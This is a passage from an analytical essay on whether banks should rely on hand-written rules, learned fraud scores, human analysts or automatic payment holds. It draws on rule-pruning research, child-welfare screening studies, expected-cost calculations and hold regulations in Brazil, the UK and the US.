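Useless rules are hard for a bank to identify and delete as rules accumulate, because the value of each rule depends on the others. Suppose a rule sends payments to analysts and catches plenty of fraud. The bank then adds a higher-priority rule that declines most of the same fraudulent payments. The older rule still fires, but it now decides only the leftover payments, which are mostly legitimate. A rule that looks poor on its own may also be valuable for the few payments that no other rule covers.

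Aparício and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai built ARMS to test whole rule sets instead of single rules. The program takes a record of past payments, with the rules each payment triggered and its eventual outcome. It can then switch off any rule and recalculate what the system would have done. It also tracks side effects. For example, if one rule blacklists suspicious email addresses and another declines payments from blacklisted addresses, switching off the first also weakens the second.

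There are too many possible rule sets to try them all, so ARMS searches among them. Its genetic method starts with a population of rule sets, each with a random selection of rules switched off, and scores each set against goals the user has chosen. It keeps the best few, combines pairs of them, makes some random changes and repeats the process, often hundreds of times.

The researchers ran ARMS on six months of data from two online merchants, choosing rule sets on earlier months and testing them on later ones. For the merchant with almost 200 rules, ARMS removed about half while the system still caught at least 95% as much fraud as before. For the other merchant, which had between 77 and 90 rules, it removed about 80% without raising the false positive rate. Both systems had this much redundancy even though people had tuned them by hand for years. Changing the priorities of the remaining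 rules brought no further gain.

These results show that much of a mature rule set can be redundant, but they give less assurance that a bank can prune it safely. The 95% condition let the first merchant's system miss one in twenty of the frauds it used to catch. The tests also used only past payments, so they could not show whether fraudsters would return to a method once the rule against it was removed. Pruning is also an ongoing task. The second merchant added 13 rules during the study, and the selection of rules to remove varied more from one period to the next than at the first merchant, whose rules stayed the same.

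The rules with the harshest action, declining a payment, were also the hardest to test. At the first merchant, the system automatically declined about 14 payments for every confirmed fraud, and in most cases nobody learned whether the declined payment was fraudulent. This is the selective labels problem again, so Aparício and colleagues left that merchant's decline rules out of the pruning.

### Rules against money laundering

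Banks also monitor transactions for money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime, and must report suspicious activity to the authorities. The Dutch Banking Association, which wants its members to use more machine learning for this, wrote in 2026 that rule-based systems often raise many false alerts and may miss complex schemes. Nordic banks surveyed by the consultancy EY reported the same problem with false alerts and expected the total number of alerts to rise over the next two years.

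The published false-positive rates are much less reliable than the general complaint. FF News reported a claim from a paper by NetGuardians, which sells monitoring software, that more than 90% of alerts at most banks are false positives. The paper credited the consultancy McKinsey. *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem* (Irwin, 2026) gives the figure of 95%, and Irwin is an executive at Shufti, which also sells compliance software. But Liminal's industry survey, *The State of AML Compliance in 2026*, puts the false-positive rate above 40% at only a quarter of banks.

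These figures are unlikely to all measure the same thing. One bank may count an alert as false if an analyst closes it, and another if it does not lead to a report to the authorities. Neither count establishes whether the customer was laundering money. Even a reliable figure of 90% would not show that rules are worse than models, because the fairly accurate model in the earlier fraud example raised alerts that were false 92.6% of the time.

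The Bank of America case gives better evidence of how monitoring goes wrong. On 13 October 2026, US agencies announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against the bank for violating money-laundering and sanctions law. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026) summarises the findings of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank's own validation reports had repeatedly found poorly set risk weights and suspicious activity below the alert thresholds. It nevertheless lowered its risk weights overall in 2021, in an exercise framed around "case load reduction". When it finally lowered its thresholds, it projected that investigations would double and that it would need about 750 more staff.

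The tests that produce such warnings are simple in principle. Mondaq's *When The Model Misses* explains that validators examine samples on both sides of a threshold. If the cases just above it are nearly all innocent, the threshold may be too low, and if the cases just below it include many suspicious ones, it is too high. At Bank of America, the tests worked but management did not act on the results, so better rules alone would not have solved the problem.

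The same case also supports more detailed rules. According to Legal 500, the bank barely monitored tens of billions of dollars that high-risk customers deposited as money orders and similar instruments, and it lumped all of these instruments together. One more condition might have exposed some of that activity. People add detail after a complaint or a loss, and undetected laundering draws no complaints, so a rule set can be too coarse in one place and cluttered in another.

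### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) offers a way to decide which distinctions should have a rule. In Kaplow's sense, a rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, settles in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as a duty to drive safely, gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it to a particular case. Rules usually take more work to create, because rule-makers must find the right answer before any case arises, while standards usually take more work to apply, because someone must find the answer each time.

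For a bank, the standard might be that an analyst should stop a payment if the customer seems to be acting under a scammer's instructions. Let C be the cost of researching, writing and testing a rule, r the cost of applying it to one alert, s the cost of an analyst's judgement on one alert, and n the number of alerts the rule will decide before it goes out of date. If both methods decide equally well, the bank should:

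**write the rule when n × (s − r) > C**

Suppose a rule costs £5,000 to write and test and almost nothing to apply, while an analyst's judgement costs £20 an alert. The rule pays for itself after 250 alerts. A broad rule that decides 12,500 alerts a year would reach that point in about a week, but a rule for one of the 4,096 combinations, with 24 alerts a year, would take more than ten years. If fraud rules changed as fast as XCON's, a typical rule would last about two years. The narrow rule would then cost £5,000, plus maintenance, to replace £960 of analysts' time.

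The calculation favours rules for common, stable situations and judgement for rare or changing ones. Errors can change this result. If a rule wrongly stops many more honest customers than an analyst would, the bank should add that harm to the cost of the rule. If analysts are inconsistent, it should add the cost of their mistakes to s. Rules are also worth writing when no judgement is needed, such as when a court orders the bank to freeze an account.

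Kaplow separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail. Rules and standards can each be simple or complex. People often compare a simple rule with a subtle standard, so some of the crudeness they attribute to rules comes from that rule's simplicity. This is a good argument for refining a crude rule that decides thousands of cases, but not for refining every rule, because each distinction costs money to draw in advance, even if the situation it describes never arises.

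### Staying just below the limit

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when they can easily find out how the rule applies to them. This is an advantage for most laws, since a driver who knows the speed limit can keep to it. But fraudsters and money launderers use their knowledge of the rules to avoid detection.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $45,000 in criminal cash can try to avoid a report by making five deposits of $9,000 on different days, a practice called structuring. A bank can respond with a rule that adds up a week's deposits, but the launderer can then spread them over a month or send several people to different branches. A rule that flags any series of deposits just under $10,000 catches more launderers, but it also flags a restaurant that takes in about $9,500 every weekend.

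US law deals with this by combining the rule with a standard. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was earned legally, but the restaurant's owner commits it only if avoiding the report was the purpose. The $10,000 limit gives banks a simple, uniform rule for large sums. They must also report smaller transactions that they have reason to find suspicious, which covers people who have learned to stay below the limit.

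Keeping rules secret offers some protection, but it weakens one of the main reasons for having them. A bank that tells every customer exactly why it held a payment also tells fraudsters which limit to avoid. If it gives only a vague reason, honest customers cannot easily dispute the decision, and fraudsters can still find the limit with a few test payments.

### What a learned model leaves open

For detection, a bank can largely replace hand-written conditions with a model that learns them. The model takes the twelve conditions as inputs and does not have to estimate the risk of each of the 4,096 combinations from that combination's 24 alerts alone. If new recipients are risky across the data as a whole, the model can apply that pattern to a combination with hardly any fraud. It can also use exact amounts and ages instead of yes/no conditions, which leaves fewer sharp limits for fraudsters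 to stay below.

The model still produces only a probability, and the bank must decide what to do with it. At both merchants that Aparício and colleagues studied, a model already scored every payment, but the merchants also used rules to turn the score and other facts into an action. ARMS showed that many of those rules were unnecessary, but not that a merchant could do without rules entirely.

Supporters of automation can replace many of the remaining rules with a table of costs. If the bank can pass, hold or block a payment, or warn or phone the customer, and each payment is either fraudulent or honest, the table needs ten costs. Separate costs for four types of customer raise that to 40, which is far more manageable than thousands of combinations. The computer can then choose the action with the lowest expected cost for each payment.

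The difficulty is that the cost of an action depends on how people respond to it. Let h be the share of frauds that a warning prevents, W the cost of annoying an honest customer with it, p the probability of fraud and M the cost of a missed fraud. The expected cost of a warning is:

**p × (1 − h) × M + (1 − p) × W**

In the earlier example, a payment with a 3% chance of fraud had an expected cost of £60 if the bank let it through and £97 if it blocked it. Suppose an unnecessary warning costs £1. If warnings prevent 20% of frauds, showing one has an expected cost of about £49 and is the best of the three options. If they prevent only 1%, showing one costs slightly more than £60, so the bank should let the payment through without a warning. Even a more accurate fraud score would not include h, the share of frauds that warnings prevent.

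The bank has to learn h by showing warnings to some customers but not to others with similar scores, and it has to test phone calls the same way. The results may differ between customers and change as scammers coach their victims to ignore warnings or lie to the bank. If the bank responds with a separate action for each type of customer and scam, it starts to rebuild the rule set that the model was supposed to replace. If the machine could only pass a payment or hold it temporarily, it would need a single threshold, and the analyst who examines the alert would choose between warning, phoning and blocking.

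## The case for leaving the judgement to analysts

An analyst can phone a customer to ask why she is making a payment, which transaction records don't show. People who want analysts to decide argue that information like this settles many of the hardest cases. A customer may have a good explanation, a hotline caller may mention something that no database holds, or several customers may describe the same new scam in one morning.

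### What a person can find out

Banks need such facts most when the victim authorises the payment herself. A thief who breaks into an account may log in from an unfamiliar phone or place, and may not know how the customer usually pays. A scam victim uses her own phone, enters her own password and approves the transfer, so checks for those signs raise no alarm. The model can still use the amount, the new recipient and whatever the bank knows about the receiving account. But a house deposit, a used car or a builder's bill can also mean a large first payment to a stranger. The scam differs in what led the customer to make the payment, and the bank often has to ask her to find that out.

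How far a phone call should change the decision depends on how often victims and honest customers give the same answer. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives:

**odds of fraud after the call = odds before the call × likelihood ratio**

With the costs used earlier, the bank should block a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the customer tells the bank on a call that the money is for a builder who is working in her kitchen, and honest customers give answers like this ten times as often as victims do. The odds fall to 1 to 90, a probability of about 1%, and the bank should let the payment through. A call can also reveal a fraud that the score missed. The bank would normally allow a payment with a 3% chance of fraud. But if the customer says the bank's security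 team told her to move her savings, and victims say this 200 times as often as honest customers do, the probability rises to 86%.

When scammers coach their victims, an innocent explanation is weaker evidence that a payment is legitimate. If victims give the builder story half as often as honest customers do, the odds that the first payment is a scam fall only to 1 to 18, a probability of 5.3%. This is still above the 4.8% threshold, so the bank should block the payment.

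In these terms, Meehl's broken leg is a fact whose likelihood ratio is so extreme that the score hardly matters. Such facts are rare, so models have trouble learning from them. If ten past payments shared an unusual feature and all ten were honest, the fraud rate among such payments could still, on that evidence alone, be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A person needs no past cases to see why a broken leg keeps someone away from the cinema, and an analyst can recognise some scams the first time she hears of them. If a customer says that a court official wants a fine paid into a private account within the hour, the analyst knows that courts do not collect fines that way.

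In child protection, the decisive facts are often in the latest report. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a Colorado county whose risk score leaves out the current allegation and relies mostly on the family's history. If a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation even if the child has no history with the agency. A child with a long history would probably score high, but the agency should not investigate unless the new report describes abuse or neglect as the law defines them.

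The county's score leaves out the allegation partly because nobody uploads the text of new reports to the state's servers. So some of what people know is missing from the score only because nobody has recorded it in a form the model can use. A bank could log its customers' answers and train its next model on them, but someone would still have to ask the questions and think of new ones when scammers changed their story.

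### A hotline that showed some wrong scores

People with better information than the score can use it to correct errors only if they notice when the score is wrong. A software fault at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study whether they do. State law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse, but hotline staff can decide whether to send an investigator for reports of neglect, truancy or parents' drug use (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2024).

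The county introduced the tool in August 2016 to help with these discretionary decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version. One model estimated the chance that the county would place a child in foster care, and another estimated the chance of a further report about the child. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and the worker saw the highest score across both models and all children in the report. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the worker also saw the label "mandatory screen-in", which meant the county should investigate. The worker could still close the report with a supervisor's approval.

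For more than a year, the tool calculated some scores from wrong inputs. Its database queries sometimes returned zero for families that had a record, which could make them look less risky than they were. Other inputs changed as workers learned more, such as which adult was the alleged perpetrator. Most of the errors in the scores were small. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared cases where workers had seen a correct score with cases where they had seen a similar but incorrect one. If workers had simply followed the score, they would have investigated the same share of both groups.

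The data ran from January 2015 to December 2017 and covered 11,802 reports in which workers had a choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues found the following rates:

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Corrected placement score of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Corrected placement score of 18 or more, after the tool | 71% |
| All cases shown as "mandatory" | 66% |
| Cases shown as "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
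| Score of 11 to 15 shown, corrected score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, other cases | around 30% |

The 66% includes both correct and incorrect labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been somewhat higher. Workers therefore followed the label less often when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They still investigated more than half of the cases with a wrong label.

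Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Even when the tool understated a high-risk child's placement score by more than 12 points, they were as likely to investigate as when the label appeared. The top band was the only one where they were noticeably less likely to investigate when the score was too high. Investigators' later decisions fit this pattern. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations with an understated score, compared with 15% of the others.

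This is good evidence that experienced staff can protect an agency from a software fault, but weaker evidence that they know things a correctly working score would miss. The workers could still find the right information by searching the county's records. An input wrongly set to zero also changes the score only if the family has a record, so the families with the most understated scores may have had files that were hard to overlook.

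The comparison also cannot distinguish workers who spotted an error from workers who paid little attention to the score, since both would investigate risky families despite a low score. The tool did affect some decisions. After it was introduced, workers investigated more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. But the study was retrospective, and the errors were not randomly assigned. The corrected score is only an estimate of risk, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right. These workers had also learned the job without a score, and people who start with one may check it less carefully.

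### Later findings from Allegheny

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' actual decisions with a policy of relying on the tool alone and investigating every child who scored 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) updated the figures after the county supplied better data. The team calculated that relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

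The comparison is slightly uneven, because the automatic policy would have investigated about 59% of these children and the workers investigated about 47%. In the original data, however, the tool alone produced the larger gap at every threshold from 10 to 20. The corrected data also show a gap of 7.8 points before the tool was introduced. The workers therefore mostly avoided a disparity that automation would have added, and did little to reduce the one that already existed.

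In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but with the better data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data did not clearly favour either. They also doubted that accuracy was the right test, because the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool. The research lab GroupLens (2022), in its summary of the original paper, describes a worker who checked parents' criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and thought that a prison term from ten years ago had nothing to do with the present report.

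A larger study is less favourable to unaided judgement. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool reduced the gap by 3.3 percentage points, mainly among high-risk reports, where investigation was usually the default. This suggests that a score can correct people's judgement as well as be corrected by it. However, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in the result.

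In a before-and-after comparison, other changes can look like effects of the tool. In the evaluation that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised, investigated neglect reports became 20% less likely to lead to an open case after the county introduced the tool. But the likelihood also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, which the county had to investigate whatever the score, so the tool probably explains little of the decline.

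The county was still using the tool in October 2026, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The department has replaced the model several times. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the newer version predicts only removal from the home. It recommends investigation for scores above 17 if at least one child is 16 or under, and recommends against investigation for scores below 11 if all the children are 12 or older. Staff can override either recommendation.

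### A randomised trial in Colorado

The trial by Grimon and Mills gives stronger evidence about what happens to children. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly selected the families whose risk scores staff could see when handling their reports. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from the home within two years. Teams of about five people heard the allegation read aloud, checked the score if they had one, and talked until they agreed on whether to investigate. They didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

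Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injury. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that chance would produce slightly less than 5% of the time. The benefit is therefore plausible but not certain. The tool's lead developer also helped to run the research programme that included the trial.

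The teams achieved this without investigating more families or giving high-scoring children more investigations. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores, since the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm. In their notes, the teams mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, the teams had less work to do piecing together a family's history and could give more attention to the new allegation.

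The teams may also have been judging how much an investigation would reduce the risk to a child. That is more useful to an agency than the score, which estimates only the risk itself. Suppose one child has a 40% chance of serious harm, and another visit would reduce it only to 38% because a caseworker came last month. A second child has a 15% chance, which a visit would reduce to 8%. Visiting the second child would prevent more harm, although the first has the higher score.

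The trial compared teams with a score to teams without one, so it supports giving analysts a score over leaving them to work alone. State law ruled out a third group in which the score decided, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate its effect. They assumed that the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated. They also assumed that children outside that 30% whom the teams had investigated would have been no worse off without the visit. For children within the 30% whom the teams had not investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

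Even with assumptions this generous to automation, the teams with a score did slightly better under realistic assumptions about benefits, though the difference was within the margin of error. Requiring an investigation at the highest score, 20, also looked unnecessary, because teams that could see the score had already found many of the children such a rule would have caught. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above when teams could see the score.

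These results seem to favour human judgement more than the bail results, in which most judges did worse than their score. This may be because the Colorado teams had just heard a new allegation that their score left out, while the judges usually decided from a written report that already contained the score.

### Inconsistency, fatigue and missing feedback

Giving analysts discretion also means accepting that some will decide differently from others. In Allegheny, workers varied less in how they treated Black and white families after the tool arrived, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, which suggests that a shared score can make people more consistent without taking the decision away from them. If three analysts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. But it takes three times as much work, and it doesn't help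 if all three believe the same false story. In Colorado, larger teams did not produce clearly better results for children.

Tired analysts may also miss things. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* quotes Erin Dalton, director of Allegheny's human services department, as saying that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year with such poor information. That is around 40 a day for the whole hotline. A bank can test whether fatigue matters by comparing analysts at the end of a shift with colleagues who have just started, using alerts from the same hour. If the tired analysts do worse, the bank can shorten shifts or send them fewer alerts.

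The lack of feedback is a more serious objection. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's hotline workers never learned what happened to the families they had discussed, whether or not the county investigated, so they had little chance to improve. People can also explain away a disagreement with the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. Those criticisms may be correct, but a caseworker could make them about almost any score, and without feedback she cannot find out when she was wrong.

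Banks can fix more of this than child protection services can. When a customer reports fraud on a payment that an analyst cleared, the bank can send the case back to that analyst. Suppose 7.4% of alerts are fraud, as in the earlier example, and one analyst misses 20% of it while another misses 30%. After 2,000 alerts, each would have seen about 148 frauds, enough that a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. At 50 alerts a day, that would take eight weeks, plus the time customers need to notice and report the fraud. For payments that analysts stop, the bank can phone some customers again later, or add old cases with known outcomes to the queue. A child protection service may wait years for an outcome, and its own decision to investigate can affect whether a child enters foster care.

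An analyst also needs time to make the phone call. With an instant payment, she has that time only if the bank has already stopped the money from leaving.

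## The case for automating one reversible action

An automatic hold gives an analyst time to decide whether a payment should go through. The software pauses every payment that reaches a single threshold and lets the rest through. The analyst can then release the paused payment, refuse it or phone the customer first. People who favour this approach want a person to make any decision to refuse a payment.

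### One threshold to adjust

A bank that automates several graded actions has much more to manage than one that automates a single action. If its software can pass a payment, show a warning, demand proof of identity, hold the payment or block it, the bank needs four thresholds to separate the five actions. Moving one threshold changes how many payments receive each of the two actions next to it, so when complaints rise, the bank cannot easily tell which threshold caused the increase.

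If the only automated action is a hold, the bank has one threshold to tune. The main error to monitor is a hold on an honest payment, and analysts find most of these errors because they review the held payments. If they used to release 90% of held payments and now release 98%, fraud has fallen, the model has got worse or the threshold is too low. The bank still has to count the frauds that pass below the threshold, as it would in any system, and it learns about those from its customers. To correct a mistaken hold, the bank only has to release the payment. If a system wrongly lowers a customer's transfer limit, requires an identity check and marks her file, the bank has to make three corrections, possibly through three teams.

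### Chow's reject option

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to decide in a 1957 paper on character recognition. A machine that reads typed characters may mistake a smudged 8 for a 3, and Chow let it reject the character instead, so that a person could read it. Let m be the probability that the machine's best guess is right, and suppose that an error costs 1 and a rejection costs t. Accepting the guess has an expected cost of 1 − m, so the machine should:

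**reject when 1 − m > t**

If rejecting a character is a tenth as bad as misreading it, the machine should reject any character it has less than a 90% chance of reading correctly. When there are only two possible answers, such as fraudulent or honest, the better guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so rejecting is never worthwhile if it is more than half as bad as an error.

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow calculated how many errors each extra rejection prevents. Lowering the rejection threshold t makes the machine reject more cases, and its guess on each newly rejected case would have been wrong with probability t. At t = 0.1, ten more rejections prevent about one error, but at t = 0.01, preventing one error takes about a hundred. A bank that keeps lowering its hold threshold faces the same diminishing returns.

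Chow's rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that delaying a decision on a rejected character does no harm. Neither assumption holds for payments. Later research on "learning to defer", in which a model either handles a case or passes it to a person, has added limits on each person's workload. But as Zeimarani and colleagues point out, the methods that account for workload still don't model irreversible actions or decision deadlines.

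### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A developer who waits can still build later, but one who builds now cannot restore the wilderness if it turns out to be worth more. Arrow and Fisher showed that a comparison of expected benefits is biased towards building if it ignores what the developer could learn by waiting, even if the developer does not mind taking risks.

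Approving an instant payment is close to irreversible. The recovery mechanism for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, returned only 9% of the money in fraud claims that customers made in 2025 and the institutions accepted. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case from the central bank's training material in which four accounts received money from five victims and forwarded it within two to four minutes. The criminals moved 863,000 reais through four layers of accounts in under five hours. If a bank refuses an honest customer's payment, she can try again, though she may have lost whatever she was trying to buy.

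Waiting has this value only if somebody learns something during the hold. If the analyst would always do what the bank would have done anyway, the hold delays the decision without preventing any harm. The victim may also learn something. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), which sets out the UK finance ministry's reasons for allowing longer delays, says the aim is to give banks time to "break the spell" of the fraudster.

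### Holding a £2,000 transfer

Adding the hold to the earlier two-action formula requires four more numbers. Let R be the cost of a review, D the cost of the delay to a legitimate customer, c the share of held frauds that the analyst stops, and w the share of legitimate payments that she wrongly refuses. As before, p is the probability of fraud, F the cost of a wrongful refusal and M the cost of a missed fraud. The expected cost of a hold is:

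**R + (1 − p)(D + wF) + p(1 − c)M**

Take a £2,000 transfer, with the same illustrative costs of £2,000 for a missed fraud and £100 for a wrongful refusal. A review costs £6 and a delay costs a legitimate customer £4. The analyst stops 70% of held frauds and wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate payments. The expected costs of the three actions, in pounds, are then:

- pass: 2,000p
- block: 100(1 − p)
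- hold: 6 + 7(1 − p) + 600p, or 13 + 593p

| Probability of fraud | Pass | Block | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £10 | £100 | £16 |
| 3% | £60 | £97 | £31 |
| 10% | £200 | £90 | £72 |
| 20% | £400 | £80 | £132 |

When the bank had only two actions, it did best to pass the payment with a 3% chance of fraud and block the one with a 10% chance. Holding is cheaper in both cases. It is cheaper than passing when the chance of fraud is above 13/1,407, or 0.9%, and cheaper than blocking when the chance is below 87/693, or 12.6%.

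That range depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the following table changes one part of the example and keeps the rest the same.

| Assumption changed | Range in which holding is cheapest |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% to 12.6% |
| Delay costs a legitimate customer £60 | 4.7% to 4.9% |
| Analyst stops 40% of held frauds | 1.6% to 6.7% |
| Analyst stops 90% of held frauds | 0.7% to 29.7% |
| Analyst makes no mistakes | 0.5% to 93.8% |
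| Wrongful refusal costs £500 | 1.8% to 43.9% |

If a delay costs £60, holding is the best choice for only a very narrow range of fraud probabilities, and at about £61 that range disappears. The analyst's mistakes mostly affect the upper end of the range. With a perfect analyst, holding is the best choice for payments with up to a 94% chance of fraud, but with one who misses 30% of frauds, that limit falls to 12.6%.

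In the earlier example of a million payments, passing all 10,790 alerts cost £1.6 million and blocking them all cost £999,000. Holding them all would cost about £615,000, of which £480,000 comes from the 240 frauds that the analysts miss. But at the UK's recorded base rate, only 0.7% of the same model's alerts would be fraud, which is below the 0.9% needed for holding to cost less than passing. Holding them all would cost about £172,000, and passing them all would cost £140,000. A bank with that little fraud would have to raise its threshold and hold only the riskier alerts.

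Holds also reduce the selective labels problem. At the error rates above, analysts would release about 9,930 of the 10,790 held payments, or 92%, and the bank could then see whether customers report those payments as fraud.

### Payments of different sizes

A threshold of 0.9% suits a £2,000 transfer but not payments of every size. A review costs the same whatever the amount, so holding a £200 transfer is worthwhile only if the probability of fraud exceeds 8.8%, while holding a £20,000 transfer is worthwhile above 0.09%. Setting a separate threshold for each payment size would bring back some of the complexity that the single hold was supposed to avoid.

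The bank can instead apply one threshold to the expected loss. If A is the amount and a missed fraud costs the whole of it, holding beats passing when p × (0.7A + 7) is greater than 13. For all but small payments, that is almost the same as:

**hold when p × A > £18.50**

The bank still has only one number to tune, but p must now be a calibrated probability. If the bank used the inflated scores of a rebalanced model, it would hold almost everything.

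This version assumes that delay is equally harmful for every payment, which is doubtful. A late house deposit can harm the buyer far more than a late transfer to a savings account. The bank could ask the customer whether the payment is urgent, but scammers tell their victims to say that it is.

### Payments that are probably fraud

When the chance of fraud is above 12.6%, blocking is the cheapest action in the example, but a bank that automates only the hold would hold these payments too. At a 20% chance, holding a payment costs £52 more than blocking it. Supporters of full automation can fairly object that the bank would be paying an analyst for a worse outcome.

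The upper limit depends on the cost of a wrongful refusal, which is the number the bank knows least about. If that cost is £500 instead of £100, the upper limit rises from 12.6% to 44%, while the lower limit moves by less than one percentage point. A bank can therefore set its hold threshold with some confidence and still have little idea where automatic blocking should begin.

The 70% figure is an average, and an analyst can also be stricter with payments she knows are very risky, refusing them unless she finds a good reason to let them through. Suppose this stops 95% of frauds but also refuses 20% of honest customers. At a 20% chance of fraud, holding would then cost about £45, compared with £80 for blocking. However, she can adjust only if she sees the score, which creates a risk that she will simply follow it.

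The argument fails for payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. At a 90% chance of fraud, blocking costs £10 and even the stricter review costs £98, nearly all of it from the few frauds the analyst still misses. A bank would do better to block such payments automatically, for example when the money is going to an account the receiving bank has already confirmed as a fraudster's. It would do this with a short list of rules based on facts someone has checked, rather than a second threshold on the score.

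### What makes a hold safe

The delay must do little harm to honest customers, and the harm usually grows with time, so a hold needs a short limit. If each hour of delay cost an honest customer £1, the bank in the example could not justify holding any £2,000 payment for more than about 60 hours. For a payment with a 3% chance of fraud, the limit would be 34 hours. The harm rarely grows this evenly. A three-hour hold on a Friday afternoon may lose someone a flat, while the same hold on a Tuesday evening may do no harm.

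The review also has to stop enough fraud to justify the wait. If analysts stopped fewer than about 13% of held frauds, no payment in the example would be worth holding. The review must also happen before the hold expires. At a 3% chance of fraud, a reviewed hold costs £31, while passing the payment at once costs £60. A hold that expires and releases the payment costs £64, because it delays the customer and any fraud still goes through.

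The bank must deliberately choose what happens to a payment if its hold expires before an analyst decides. By then the time is already lost, so the choice is again between passing and blocking. On cost alone, the bank should refuse undecided payments above the earlier threshold of 4.8%. But this turns the hold into a delayed automatic block, and on a day when half the analysts are ill, many customers would be refused without a human decision. Releasing undecided payments avoids this but gives fraudsters a reason to flood the queue. The default can affect many cases. In the simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, 52% of alerts under one fixed rule expired when analysts' shifts did not match demand.

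Lifting the hold must also be quick, and it should not depend on the customer's persistence. The payment company Adyen lets online platforms that use its service write a rule that automatically disables payouts to a user. Staff can then open a log of these actions and either unblock the user or keep the block. Unblocking takes one click, but the documentation describes no time limit after which payouts resume, so a block can last indefinitely if nobody opens the log.

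Brazil has a stronger measure that is harder to undo. Since September 2025, an institution that has marked a Pix user for involvement in fraud must reject every transfer to or from that user, except returns. The mark lasts five years. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, a September 2026 rule lets users contest the mark and requires a decision within seven days. Automatically applying such marks based on the score alone would be much closer to a block than to a hold, even though an appeal could remove them.

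A hold does less damage if it covers one payment rather than the whole account. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, has proposed guidance on protecting older customers. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) would let a firm restrict an account only if the firm has a way to let legitimate transactions, such as regular bill payments, go through.

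### Hold powers in Brazil, the UK and the United States

Hold powers differ widely in what can trigger them and how long they last. The table compares two powers on Pix, the UK's extra delay, and two US rules, one of which is still a proposal.

| Power | Trigger | Who may impose it | Maximum length | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix, outgoing payment | Suspicious payment | Paying institution | 30 minutes by day, 60 at night | Payment settles |
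| Pix, incoming payment | Suspected fraud | Receiving institution | 72 hours | Institution must return the money or lift the block |
| UK extra delay | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Payer's bank | End of the fourth business day after the order | Bank must execute the payment unless it has grounds to refuse |
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Reasonable belief that someone is financially exploiting an older or impaired customer | Authorised supervisory, compliance or legal staff | 55 business days | Hold expires |
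| Proposed FINRA Rule 2166 | Reasonable belief in fraud against any adult customer | Authorised staff, under similar rules | 10 business days | Delay expires |

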